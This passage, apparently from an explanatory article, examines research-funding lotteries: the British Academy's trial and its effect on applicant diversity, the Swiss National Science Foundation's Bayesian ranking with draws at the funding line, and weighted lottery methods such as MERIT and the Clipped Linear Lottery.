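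In mid-2024, Emond put the pass rate at 60%, the overall success rate at 27%, and the number of applications at a little over 900 a round. The table uses 900 for simplicity and compares the resulting figures with those from the first seven years of the New Zealand scheme.

| | Explorer Grants, 2013–2019 | British Academy, one round in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 394 | about 900 |
| Cleared the bar | 86 (22%) | about 540 (60%) |
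| Won a grant | 56 (14%) | about 240 (27%) |
| Chance of winning once in the pool | 65% | 45% |
| Share of rejections made by the draw | 9% | about 45% |

Nearly half of the British Academy's rejections come from the draw, so it takes a large share of the decision away from the assessors. This doesn't prove that the Academy's standards are lower, since Emond described most of its applications as fully suitable for funding. The Academy also asks only for sound small projects, while New Zealand asks for ideas that might transform a field.

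It is less clear whether the draw has saved the assessors time. They no longer rank proposals, which many probably welcome. Liu and colleagues cite an Australian study in which two panels sorted applications into three categories instead of ranking them, and nearly everyone involved thought this was a vast improvement. But the Academy now receives many more applications, and Fellows still assess every one against the bar.

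### Losing the draw and trying again

An applicant who loses the Academy's draw learns that the proposal was good enough but the money ran out. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) quotes the Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, as saying that early-career researchers found this easier to report to their departments than an ordinary rejection, though he called the evidence anecdotal.

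Losers may resubmit the same proposal once, unchanged, but it has to clear the quality bar again to enter the draw. At the 2024 odds, an applicant whose proposal cleared the bar both times would have about a 70% chance of winning at least once. New rules for the round that closed on 4 November 2026 also make unsuccessful applicants sit out the next round before resubmitting. Fang and Casadevall's plan for the NIH was more generous, since it would have let losers straight into the next draw.

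The Academy could check how consistently Fellows apply its quality bar from one round to the next by counting how many of these resubmissions pass again unchanged. If many failed, getting into the pool would depend partly on luck, or on which Fellow read the proposal.

The trial was originally due to end in 2025. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions* says it will continue for six more rounds, until 2028. In autumn 2024 the Academy also began using a draw for its seed funding for early-career researchers, but it has no plans to extend the method to its other schemes. Swain explained in Times Higher Education's *British Academy trials awarding research grants by lottery* (2022) that he thought the candidates and proposals for the Academy's postdoctoral fellowships, which cover most of a researcher's salary for three years, were too complex to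 choose between by lottery. Like New Zealand's council, the Academy has kept its lottery to small grants for exploratory work.

### A larger and different group of applicants

Applications have risen by about 70% since the draw began. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports roughly 600 applications a round before the draw and more than 1,100 in the latest round. The Academy made 456 awards in 2025–26, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025-2026* (2026). If applications stayed near 1,100 a round, about 21% of applicants succeeded that year, and an applicant who reached the draw had roughly a one-in-three chance.

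*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) provides the best evidence on who these new applicants are. It compares the change in applicants to the Small Research Grants with the change in applicants to the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships, which have no draw. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to remove trends that affect every scheme, such as growing diversity in the profession.

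They found about 500 additional applicants a year. Numbers rose both at the research-intensive Russell Group universities and elsewhere, and in every demographic category they examined. The number of Asian and British Asian applicants rose disproportionately, while white applicants made up a smaller share.

The comparison assumes that, without a draw, applications to the three schemes would have changed in similar ways. That is debatable, because a fellowship that pays a salary for years attracts different people from a £10,000 grant. The Academy also began giving feedback when it introduced the draw, and it promised applicants they would spend less time polishing their applications. Thomas and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of these changes. Emond, one of the paper's three authors, runs the scheme, and Barnett is one of the trial's official evaluators.

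Shah thinks people who had assumed the Academy was not for them decided to apply because they saw it doing something radical. If he is right, the most important effect of the draw so far came from announcing it.

### Who wins among those who apply

A group can win a larger share of grants because more of its members apply or because those who apply succeed more often. Reports about the trial tend not to distinguish between the two. A draw among proposals above the quality bar directly affects only the success rate of those who apply.

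The figures Shah gave to Times Higher Education cover four rounds. Before the draw, non-white researchers submitted 25% of applications and won 19% of awards, so their success rate was about 70% of white applicants'. Afterwards, they submitted 35% and won 34%, and their success rate was about 96% of white applicants'. If the old gap in success rates had persisted, their larger share of applications alone would have raised their share of awards to 27 or 28%. By this calculation, a little over half of the 15-point increase in their share of awards came from their larger share of applications, and the rest came from the narrower gap in success rates.

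The Academy's announcement three months later implies a different split. The last column of the table shows the share of awards each group would have won if more of its members had applied but the old gap in success rates had remained.

| Group and source | Share of applications | Share of awards | Awards with the old gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white (Times Higher Education) | 25% → 35% | 19% → 34% | 27–28% |
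| Asian or Asian British (British Academy) | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% | 16% |

For Asian applicants, about five of the six extra points came from the increase in applications. In the Academy's figures, Black researchers went from 3% to 4% of applications and from 2% to 3% of awards, but these numbers are too small and too heavily rounded to divide up in this way.

The two sources are also hard to reconcile. If their figures were comparable, the share of awards going to applicants of mixed or other ethnicity (the non-white total minus the Asian and Black figures) would have risen from about 6% to 14%, though these applicants submitted only about 12% of applications. More likely, the sources cover different rounds or differ in how they count people who did not state their ethnicity. The British Academy's *'Promising' results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) gives a third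 pair of numbers, with the share of winners from Black, Asian and other ethnic backgrounds rising from 18% to 27%.

Luck in the draw can also change these shares. If a third of a pool of 540 came from one group and the Academy drew 240 winners, the group's share of the awards could easily differ from a third by four or five percentage points. Over four such rounds the margin would shrink to about two points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain Shah's figures. Luck matters more in smaller schemes, and NERC found that the small apparent reduction in bias from its own lottery depended heavily on the particular draw.

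The Academy's earlier rounds also give reason to doubt that the draw itself made the difference. Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, the two academics evaluating the trial, analysed those rounds before it began. They concluded that random allocation would not have changed awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky-dip for research funding*.

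This seems to contradict the Academy's other data. A draw among all applicants would have given non-white researchers about 25% of the awards on average, but they actually won 19%. The most likely explanation is that Barnett and Clarke simulated a draw only among proposals that assessors had judged good enough to fund. If so, the gap arose earlier, when assessors decided which proposals were fundable. Assessors at the Academy still make that decision, so replacing the final selection with a draw is unlikely to close the gap.

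Non-white applicants may still have become more successful for other reasons. The new applicants may have had stronger proposals, or Fellows may judge differently when they only have to decide whether a proposal is good enough. Figures on how many applicants from each group cleared the bar would help settle this, but the Academy's announcement of the results gives only the numbers of applications and awards.

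Times Higher Education reported in 2022 that the scheme had supported 160 projects at 64 universities the previous year. In the first year of the draw, the winners came from 93 institutions, some of which had never held one of these grants before. This increase is weak evidence that the draw spread awards more widely, because the Academy has also been making many more awards, which would reach more universities however it chose them. The share of awards going to independent scholars or to researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London is more informative, and it rose only from 85% to 87%.

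### What the money produced

New Zealand's draw created a natural experiment. All applicants in the pool had passed review by the same panels, and chance alone decided who received money, so later differences between winners and losers should reflect the grant. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years.

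Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The grants might have cut a researcher's output by a third or raised it by more than a third, so the study is too small to show whether they had much effect. Like the survey, it had too few losers, because a year in which everyone in the pool wins leaves nobody to compare the winners with. Counts of papers after four years are also a poor measure of a scheme meant to find the rare idea that transforms a field.

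The British study should be more precise because hundreds of applicants lose each draw. Barnett and Clarke plan to compare the careers of winners and losers, and the Academy calls the study the largest experiment of its kind. The grants last for up to two years, and the Academy extended the trial partly because three years was too short to collect the results. In its annual report, the Academy gives an average of 2.5 publications and six dissemination activities per award, and more than £17 of further funding for every £1 invested. Without the same figures for the draw's losers, nobody can tell how much of this the grants caused. Shah has said the draw funds more ideas that "go against the stream", but he gave no figures.

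Even a very precise comparison of winners and losers would show only the value of receiving a grant, not whether a panel's ranking would have picked better projects than the draw did. Testing that would require knowing which proposals the assessors would have ranked highest, but in both schemes they record only whether each proposal is good enough.

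## Drawing lots only at the funding line: Switzerland

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, draws lots only among proposals that are too close to the funding line to separate. Since 2022 it has identified these proposals with a statistical model, which also corrects for assessors who mark harshly or generously. Lots account for only about 4% of the SNSF's rejections, compared with about 45% of the British Academy's.

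### From one fellowship to every scheme

The SNSF first drew lots in a pilot from 2018 to 2020 for Postdoc.Mobility, a fellowship that lets researchers with a recent doctorate spend up to two years abroad. In Trentacosti's *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* (2021), Marco Bieri, a scientific officer at the foundation, explains that the SNSF expected many more applications and had to change its procedure anyway. Panels sometimes had to choose between proposals they found virtually impossible to tell apart using the official criteria. The foundation worried that they would fall back on irrelevant criteria or give one criterion too much weight.

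Bieri says that applicants asked mostly technical questions and that none objected to the draw itself. Panel members had more doubts. Some feared the draw would harm the foundation's reputation or thought chance had no place in a system based on merit. He says their trust in the draw grew as they used it.

In 2021 the foundation allowed lots to be drawn in all its schemes. According to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, the draw is for rare cases in which proposals "notch up the exact same score" and there is no objective way left to separate them. Egger, the research council's president, called a draw the fairest solution in such cases because it is blind. In March 2021, 9 of the 278 project proposals in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering went into a draw.

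To make the draw, someone takes opaque capsules, each holding a proposal's number, one at a time from a clear bowl. The proposals are ranked in the order their capsules come out. The foundation films this, and its decision letters tell applicants when a draw settled the result. Swiss law allows the practice, and the Federal Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that randomised decisions must be transparent and credible.

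At first, a committee decided which proposals were too close to separate. That left room for favouritism, because a committee that liked a proposal could rate it just high enough to avoid the draw. The foundation adopted a more consistent method in 2022 as part of a wider reform. Panel members now vote individually, and under the SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*, the funding line is decided separately, after the scientific evaluation.

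### How votes become a pool

*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method, which draws on earlier work on ranking baseball players and hospitals. Egger was one of the four researchers, and two of the others had worked on the foundation's data team.

They wanted to replace simple averages, which can mislead when some panel members cannot vote. If a harsh assessor has a conflict of interest and sits out one proposal, that proposal's average goes up for no good reason. Their model treats each vote as a sum:

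vote = overall average + quality of the proposal + strictness of the assessor + noise

Noise is whatever the other terms do not explain. The model is hierarchical, meaning it treats each proposal and each assessor as one of a group. If an assessor has cast only a few votes, all of them low, the model treats the low scores as partly due to chance and pulls its estimate of the assessor's strictness towards the average.

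The procedure has six steps:

1. Each panel member votes on every proposal for which they have no conflict of interest.
2. The model uses all the votes together to estimate how good each proposal is, how strict each member is and how much noise there is.
3. A computer generates thousands of sets of quality estimates that are plausible given the votes, and ranks the proposals in each set.
4. A proposal's average position across these rankings is its expected rank. The range covering the middle half of its positions is its 50% credible interval.
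5. The foundation counts down the list until the money runs out. The expected rank of the last proposal it can afford is the provisional funding line.
6. Proposals whose intervals lie entirely on the better side of the line win, and those entirely on the worse side lose. Proposals whose intervals contain the line form the pool.

Suppose five assessors vote on six proposals, and there is money for three awards. One assessor marks about two points lower than the others and cannot vote on proposal C, because she works at the applicant's university. The other four each give C and D a 7. C's average is therefore 7.0, while D's is 6.6 because the harsh assessor gave it a 5. A ranking by averages would fund C and reject D, although all four assessors who voted on both rated them equally.

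The missing assessor scored other proposals harshly, so the model lowers its estimate for C to, say, 6.7. A small gap remains because the model makes smaller corrections when it has few votes. The table assumes that each quality estimate has a standard deviation of 0.4 and that the errors are independent.

| Proposal | Average vote | Estimated quality | Expected rank | 50% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
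| A | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 1 | Funded |
| B | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2 | Funded |
| C | 7.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3–4 | Draw |
| D | 6.6 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 3–4 | Draw |
| E | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5 | Rejected |
| F | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6 | Rejected |

A proposal's expected rank is one plus the chance that each of its rivals is better. For C, the chances for A, B, D, E and F in turn give

1 + 0.99 + 0.89 + 0.43 + 0.03 + 0.00 = 3.34

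C ranks third and there is money for three awards, so the funding line is at about 3.3. Only C's and D's intervals contain that score, so those two proposals go into a draw for the third award. If there were money for only two awards, there would be no draw, because no other proposal's interval overlaps B's.

A wider interval makes a larger pool. The 50% interval is a low standard of certainty, because a proposal whose interval lies just clear of the line can have up to a one-in-four chance of belonging on the other side. Heyard and colleagues call the figure "a political choice", made to keep the pools small because lotteries are controversial. The model itself does not require a draw, since a funder that trusted it completely could fund C, which is slightly ahead. Small changes in the votes can also move a proposal into or out of the pool.

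### The test on the 2020 fellowships

The researchers tried the method on real votes from the February 2020 Postdoc.Mobility call. This produced simulated recommendations, which also appear in Heyard, Ott and colleagues' *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias*. The panels met remotely because of the pandemic, and members voted without seeing one another's scores.

| Panel | Members | Applications | Discussed | Awards available | Reliability | Pool found |
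|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 14 | 23 | 11 | 4 | 0.33 | No |
| Social sciences | 14 | 38 | 18 | 7 | 0.40 | No |
| Biology | 26 | 35 | 18 | 8 | 0.50 | No |
| Medicine | 17 | 35 | 14 | 7 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 29 | 50 | 18 | 6 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Total | 100 | 181 | 79 | 32 | | 2 of 5 |

Two panel members had already scored each of the 181 applications. Based on those scores, the foundation set aside 102 clearly excellent or clearly weak applications before any discussion. The 32 awards were available to the remaining 79.

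Although the applications discussed were the hard middle group, the model produced a lottery pool in only two panels, partly because the panels were large. The reliability figures appear to be for single members, in which case the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.87 to 0.96 for a whole panel's average, much higher than a funder can expect from three outside reviewers. These values also overstate the panels' reliability, because the members had all heard the same two colleagues present each application, so their errors were not independent.

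Low agreement within a panel did not necessarily produce a lottery pool. The humanities panel agreed less than the medical panel, but only the medical panel had a pool. A pool forms when several proposals are rated close together at the point where the money runs out. The test showed that the method would seldom require a draw, but it could not show whether panels using it would choose better fellows.

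### How many proposals enter a draw

*An almost fair system under stress*, an article in the foundation's magazine Horizons, put the share of project applications decided by lot at 4.5%. *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), which the foundation commissioned from the consultancies CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic, gives a fuller count. It covers 4,383 proposals submitted to ten groups of panels since 2022. About 6% of all the proposals, or 8% of those that panels discussed, entered a draw. Of the proposals that entered a draw, 60% won.

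By these figures, the draw eliminated about 100 of the roughly 2,700 rejected proposals, which gives the 4%. But the SNSF is a large funder, and it evaluated 8,997 proposals in 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*. If 6% still entered a draw, the pools held about 540 proposals, roughly as many as in one round at the British Academy.

Many panel members thought the draw decided too much. In interviews, several suggested that it should settle 5–10% of awards and said that the real figure could be 25–33%. The consultants call such concerns "largely unfounded", which is true on average but unfair to some of the people who raised them. Thirteen of the 55 panels held no draw, but four put more than a fifth of the proposals they discussed into one. The highest share was 29%, in two fellowship panels for the humanities and social sciences. One interviewee described pools of six or seven proposals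 in which half were clearly stronger than the rest, though all had the same chance in the draw.

Pools grow when many proposals score close to the funding line or when assessors disagree about them. Assessors rarely use the bottom of the scale, and 55% of nearly 40,000 votes were a 7, 8 or 9. One panel member said that giving low marks felt offensive after all the work applicants had put in. Preselection brings the scores even closer together by removing the best or worst proposals before the vote. A panel that disliked the lottery could probably shrink its pools by spreading its votes more widely, even if it saw no real differences between the proposals. The consultants warn against manipulating the draw in this way.

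CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic also ranked the discussed proposals by simple averages to see what the model changes. Almost every proposal that won or lost outright under the model would have had the same result under averages. The main difference was that 8.2% of the proposals went to a draw under the model, while only 1.3% would have tied at the line under averages. Of those 8.2%, a little under half would have won outright under averages and slightly more would have lost.

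The foundation's current practice therefore differs slightly from the tie-breaking it described in 2021. Most proposals in the pools had different average scores, but according to the model, the differences were too uncertain to act on. The SNSF still refers to proposals "of exactly the same scientific quality" in its *Evaluation procedure*, but uses the more accurate word "similar" in its *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025).

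That gap may explain some of the mistrust. Of the 175 panel members who answered the consultants' survey, only 62% said they understood the ranking method reasonably well or very well. Most interviewees still supported a draw at the funding line in principle. One panel member said that without it, "you are really going to invent arguments to reject". The consultants mainly recommended explaining the method better, but added that the foundation could narrow the credible interval if it wanted fewer draws.

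Project proposals to the SNSF have increased by 55% since October 2021, and from the April 2026 deadline researchers may submit only one in any 12 months. Those whose proposal lost a draw are exempt, according to the SNSF's *Greater demand, fewer financial resources*, so they can try again without waiting out the year. The British Academy has no such exemption for applicants who lose its draw.

### What remains of one assessor's influence

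An assessor who marks every proposal down by a point has little effect under the model, whichever proposals they vote on. A preference for one kind of work is harder to remove. Suppose an assessor adds two points to every proposal based on experiments and takes two off every other proposal. If there are equal numbers of each, the assessor's average looks normal and the model makes no correction for strictness. It treats the deviations as noise, which the other members' votes only dilute. On a panel of 14, this assessor would create a gap of almost 0.3 points between the two kinds of proposal. In the consultants' data, 30% of discussed proposals had averages within half a point of the funding line, so a gap that size could change some results.

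If the whole panel prefers experiments, the model counts the extra points experiments receive as quality. The draw also offers little protection, because agreement among panelists narrows the credible intervals, which tends to shrink the lottery pool. Heyard and colleagues accept this limit, quoting the statisticians Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, who warned that "no amount of fancy statistical footwork will overcome basic inadequacies" in the data.

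A persuasive panel member can win others over to a personal preference. At least two members, called referees, study each proposal, present it to the others and recommend a score. The others vote in secret, which stops them from copying a senior colleague's vote, but they have already heard the referees, and everyone's votes then appear on screen with names. Under the SNSF guidelines, the chair may ask members to explain a vote that differs by three or more points from the nearest referee's recommendation. This rule should deter careless or spiteful votes, but it may also deter a lone member from backing an unusual idea.

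Referees matter most for proposals that the panel never discusses. Their recommendations determine which proposals skip discussion, although any panel member can ask for one to be discussed. In the consultants' data, 28% of all proposals skipped discussion, as did 60% of Postdoc.Mobility proposals. At the end of the process, the committee that sets the funding line also has discretion, since it may fund none of the proposals in the pool instead of drawing lots.

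The draw does limit individual influence at the funding line, where a single vote is most likely to be decisive. If one assessor in the six-proposal example had given D an 8 instead of a 7, D's estimated quality would have risen to about 6.8, just above C's 6.7. Under a strict ranking, D would then have received the last award instead of C. Under the Swiss method, both would still have entered the draw with an even chance.

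## How to turn review scores into odds

Funders that draw lots usually give every proposal in the pool the same chance. In 2024, Feliciani and colleagues knew of no funding lottery that had worked differently. But the proposals in a pool rarely look equally good. In the six-proposal Swiss example, C had a 57% chance of being better than D according to the model, yet the two had equal chances in the draw. Jamie Shaw, writing for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, considers weighted lotteries, which give some applications better odds than others. To run one, a funder would need a rule for turning imperfect scores into odds, and a reason to draw lots at all when its own scores favour C.

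### Why uncertainty alone does not justify a draw

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* proves that a funder with a complete probability model of its scores always has a fixed choice at least as good as any lottery. Such a model uses the reviews to assign a probability to every possible set of true qualities, as the Swiss model does.

Once the reviews are in, the funder can calculate the expected value of each possible ranking. The number of rankings is finite, so at least one has the highest value. The expected value of drawing lots among rankings is a weighted average of their values, so it cannot exceed that of the best ranking.

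In the Swiss example, C's estimated quality was 6.7 and D's was 6.6. Always funding C gives an expected quality of 6.7, while tossing a coin gives 6.65. If the estimates had been equal, both methods would have given the same expected quality. Tossing a coin doesn't improve the expected outcome, whatever the funder wants from the research. A funder hoping for rare breakthroughs, for example, should pick the proposals most likely to produce them.

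This is awkward for lotteries at the funding line, because their defenders usually argue that nobody can be sure which borderline proposals are better. That uncertainty means a draw loses little expected quality compared with funding the proposals that seem best, but it gives no reason to expect the draw to choose better ones.

Even unreliable scores can hold information that is lost when every proposal gets equal odds. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference, ICLR, rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing the extra papers by average review score would have put them 6.6 percentile points higher in the citation rankings after two years than drawing them at random. With 1% more papers, the gap would have been 10.7 points. Wang's hypothetical lottery included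 every rejected paper, however weak, so the gap is probably smaller among proposals that have cleared a quality bar. Wang found no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers.

Wang mainly studied the "golden ticket", which lets one panel member get a proposal funded when the others would reject it. Ranking papers by how far their most enthusiastic reviewer differed from the rest, after adjusting for the average score, did about as well as a random draw. This suggests basing odds on the average score rather than on one reviewer's enthusiasm. However, the study used only scores, and reviewers with a real golden ticket might know something that their scores do not show. It also measured average citations, so it could not show whether lone supporters are better at spotting rare, major successes.

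### Three reasons to draw lots anyway

The proof assumes that the funder trusts its model and cares only about the expected value of what it funds. A funder that rejects either assumption may have a reason to randomise.

Funders often have good reason to distrust the model, because they seldom learn the true quality of proposals and so have little to check it against. According to *A Principled Approach*, models that treat reviewers as simply strict or lenient have often performed poorly in practice. Without a believable probability that D is better than C, a funder can't calculate which choice has the higher expected value.

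Such a funder may instead want protection against the worst case. Suppose it has one award and two proposals it cannot tell apart. If it always follows a hunch that reflects a prejudice, it will pick the worse proposal every time. If it tosses a coin, it will pick the better one half the time, whichever that is.

The third reason is fairness to applicants. The philosopher John Broome argued that when several people have a claim to something indivisible, each person's chance of getting it should match the strength of their claim. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) sets out this rule. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, illustrate it with two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 51% chance of survival and the other with 49%. Always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting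 the kidney because of a two-point difference.

Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objected that under Broome's rule, a patient who stood to lose a finger could win the only dose of a medicine over a patient who would die without it. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving some places outright to the strongest candidates and filling the rest by a weighted draw among candidates near the cutoff. In their simulations, filling half of the places by such a draw lowered the average success rate of those selected by less than five percentage points.

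Broome's argument is weaker for research grants than for kidneys. Funders pay for research to get results, and they may owe applicants only an honest assessment. The strength of an applicant's claim is also hard to judge.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) uses probabilities instead of measuring claims. Under its rule, a proposal's chance of winning should match the probability that it is among the best. If C and D were competing for one award, C would get a 57% chance and D 43%. A funder can also guarantee each proposal only a fraction of its fair chance. If that fraction is one half, D would be sure of at least a 21.5% chance, and the funder could give C the remaining 78.5%. The rule needs a probability model, so a funder that uses it knowingly accepts a small loss in expected quality for the sake of fairness.

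Jain and colleagues tested a practical way to estimate such odds on Swiss records of unemployed people, where the goal was to help those most likely to be out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 versions placed in the top quarter got help, and everyone else's odds depended on how many versions had placed them there. With one type of model, lots decided about a third of the places, but the share of recipients who stayed unemployed for at least a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

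A grant funder could set odds by resampling its reviews, as Butters and colleagues did for the Volkswagen trial. A proposal that won in 300 of 500 resamplings would get a 60% chance of funding.

Randomising also helps applicants when several funders share opinions, because otherwise a proposal that one of them rejects is likely to be rejected by all. Jain and colleagues simulated three or more decision-makers ranking the same candidates. A draw that lowered each decision-maker's expected success by about 2% reduced the share of candidates whom everyone rejected by more than 20%.

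### MERIT: preparing for the worst case

*A Principled Approach* proposes a method called MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k) for funders that do not trust any probability model. The funder starts by giving each proposal a range of plausible quality instead of a single estimate. The range might run from the lowest review score to the highest, or cover the average scores that result from leaving out one reviewer at a time. One proposal is clearly better than another if its range lies entirely above the other's, but if the ranges overlap, the funder cannot tell which is better.

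Many rankings may fit these ranges. For any one of them, the expected number of truly top proposals that the funder supports is the sum of those proposals' odds. MERIT chooses the odds that make this sum as large as possible under the least favourable ranking:

maximise, over the odds p, the minimum over possible rankings of (sum of p_i for the proposals ranked in the top k)

Here k is the number of awards and p_i is the chance that proposal i wins one. The calculation is like a game in which the funder announces its odds and an opponent then picks the true ranking under which those odds perform worst. MERIT also satisfies a validity rule that a funder never rejects a proposal while funding one that is clearly worse.

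Suppose there are two awards and four proposals, with these ranges:

- W: 7 to 9
- X: 4 to 8
- Y: 4 to 6
- Z: 3 to 6

W is clearly better than Y and Z, and only X could outrank it, so W must be one of the best two. The other could be X, Y or Z. If the funder gave any of these three less than a one-third chance, the opponent would name that proposal as the other member of the top two. MERIT therefore funds W outright and gives X, Y and Z a one-third chance each.

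A threshold lottery with a quality bar of 3 would give all four proposals the same chance. Of the six possible pairs of winners, three leave out W, and each of those three includes Y or Z. The lottery would therefore break the validity rule half the time. The table compares the two methods with a third, which funds the proposals whose ranges have the highest midpoints.

| Method | Odds for W, X, Y, Z | True top two funded, worst case | True top two funded, if the midpoints are right |
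|---|---|---|---|
| Highest midpoints | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold lottery | 1/2 each | 1 | 1 |
| MERIT | 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

MERIT has the best worst case, but it does worse than choosing by midpoints if the midpoints are right. It ignores how much the ranges overlap, so X has the same odds as Z although X's range extends much higher. In an extreme case, two proposals compete for one award, one with a range of 0 to 10 and the other 1 to 2. MERIT gives each a 50% chance, although most people would think the first is the better bet.

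How the funder sets the ranges can matter more than which lottery it uses. The MERIT team tried both MERIT and the Swiss rule on 353 Swiss proposals from 2020. Using ranges from the Swiss model, both methods put less than 4% of proposals into a draw. When the team built wider ranges by letting every missing vote take any value on the scale, both methods put 27% into a draw.

In the team's simulations, MERIT funded about as many of the best proposals as a ranking based on the Swiss model when reviewers' errors followed the pattern that model assumes. In worst-case tests, it sometimes funded more of the best proposals than the Swiss rule did, by up to 19 percentage points. This advantage is expected, since MERIT was designed for the worst case.

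MERIT can also lower a proposal's odds when more awards are available, which is hard to explain to applicants. If there were only one award, W and X would each have a one-half chance, since no other proposal could be the best. Adding a second award cuts X's chance to one third. The team proved that no method can always get the best worst case without sometimes lowering a proposal's odds when the budget grows. The Swiss rule has the same problem. On the 2020 data, raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' odds from 75% to 52%.

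### How one review can upset a draw

In most partial lotteries, a tiny difference in score can decide whether a proposal enters the draw. Goldberg and colleagues, who also designed MERIT, give an example with eight candidates and two awards. The strongest candidate wins outright, and the next two have even chances of the other award. If one reviewer raises the fourth candidate's score by a point, that candidate enters the draw. The fourth candidate's chance rises from zero to one third, and the chances of the other two each fall from one half to one third.

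Much larger upsets are possible in theory. Suppose ten proposals compete for three awards under the Swiss rule. Three have ranges of 0 to 10 and best estimates of 5, and the other seven have ranges that end at 4.9. The funding line is at 5, which only the first three ranges contain, so those three proposals win. If the third proposal's estimate falls to 4.9, the line falls to 4.9 too, and all ten ranges contain it. All ten proposals then enter the draw with a 30% chance each, including two that had been certain to win and whose scores have not changed.

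Goldberg and colleagues searched real review data for the most disruptive one-point change to a single review. They used the Swiss proposals and the papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences, treating the papers as competing for a limited number of talks. The table gives the largest resulting change in any one candidate's chance when there were places for 10% of candidates.

| Reviews | MERIT | Swiss rule |
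|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Swiss proposals, 2020 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

These are worst cases, so most one-point changes would have a smaller effect. The researchers also built the ranges by leaving out one reviewer at a time, which the Swiss foundation does not do, so the 0.92 is weak evidence about the foundation's own draws. An ordinary ranking is even more sensitive at the funding line, where one point can move a proposal's chance of funding from 0 to 1.

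Under an ordinary ranking, changing one proposal's score can move only one award, but under a lottery it can change the odds of many proposals. When half of the NeurIPS papers could win a place, a one-point change in one review shifted MERIT's odds by a total of about 206 across all the papers, equivalent to moving 103 of roughly 2,000 places. This may be because many sets of odds are equally good in the worst case, and a small change in a score can switch the calculation from one set to another.

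### A straight line from score to odds

In May 2026, Goldberg and colleagues proposed a method without sharp edges, which they call the Clipped Linear Lottery. A proposal's odds rise in a straight line with its score, from certain rejection at the bottom to certain acceptance at the top:

odds = w × score + b, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

Scores run from 0 to 1. The funder chooses the slope w, which sets how much a better score raises a proposal's odds, and then sets the intercept b so that the odds of all the proposals add up to the number of awards.

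Goldberg and colleagues illustrate the rule with four candidates, two awards, a slope of 2 and an intercept of −0.6. In the table, 0.2 and 0.9 stand in for the lowest and highest scores. Any score up to 0.3 would give the same result as 0.2, and any score of 0.8 or more would give the same result as 0.9.

| Score | 2 × score | Minus 0.6 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
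| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

The odds add up to 2, the number of awards. The weakest candidate loses, the strongest wins, and the two in the middle enter a draw that favours the better one.

Suppose each score is the average of four reviews, and one reviewer raises the second candidate's mark by 0.2. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.45, which would lift the candidate's odds from 0.2 to 0.3. But the odds would then add up to 2.1, so the intercept has to fall by 0.05. The second candidate ends up with 0.25 and the third with 0.75.

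Goldberg and colleagues proved a general limit on such changes. If one review changes by δ, the odds of all the candidates together change by at most

L × δ

where L is a number that the funder picks in advance. When scores are averages of r reviews, the funder achieves this limit by setting the slope to w = L × r / 2. In the example, w is 2 and r is 4, so L is 1. The reviewer's change of 0.2 could therefore have moved the odds by at most 0.2 in total, and it actually moved them by 0.1.

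L limits how much one review can change a proposal's chance of an award. The chances always add up to the number of awards, so any gain for one proposal comes from the others, and no proposal's chance can change by more than half of L × δ. With L at 1, a reviewer who switched from the lowest possible mark to the highest could change a proposal's chance by at most 50 percentage points.

A tighter cap also makes the scores count for less. If each of four reviewers can move a proposal's chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points, a proposal with perfect marks from all four is at most 40 points more likely to win than one with all zeros.

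In a larger call with 100 proposals, 20 awards, four reviews each and L at 1, the winners' average score can be at most 0.1 below the top 20's on the 0-to-1 scale. With a draw among all 100, the shortfall could reach 0.8. Goldberg and colleagues showed that no rule with the same cap could guarantee a shortfall below 0.08, so the straight-line rule is close to the best available.

Unlike MERIT, the rule also never lowers anyone's odds when the budget grows. It always gives candidates with similar scores similar odds, which partly addresses Broome's concern about near-equals.

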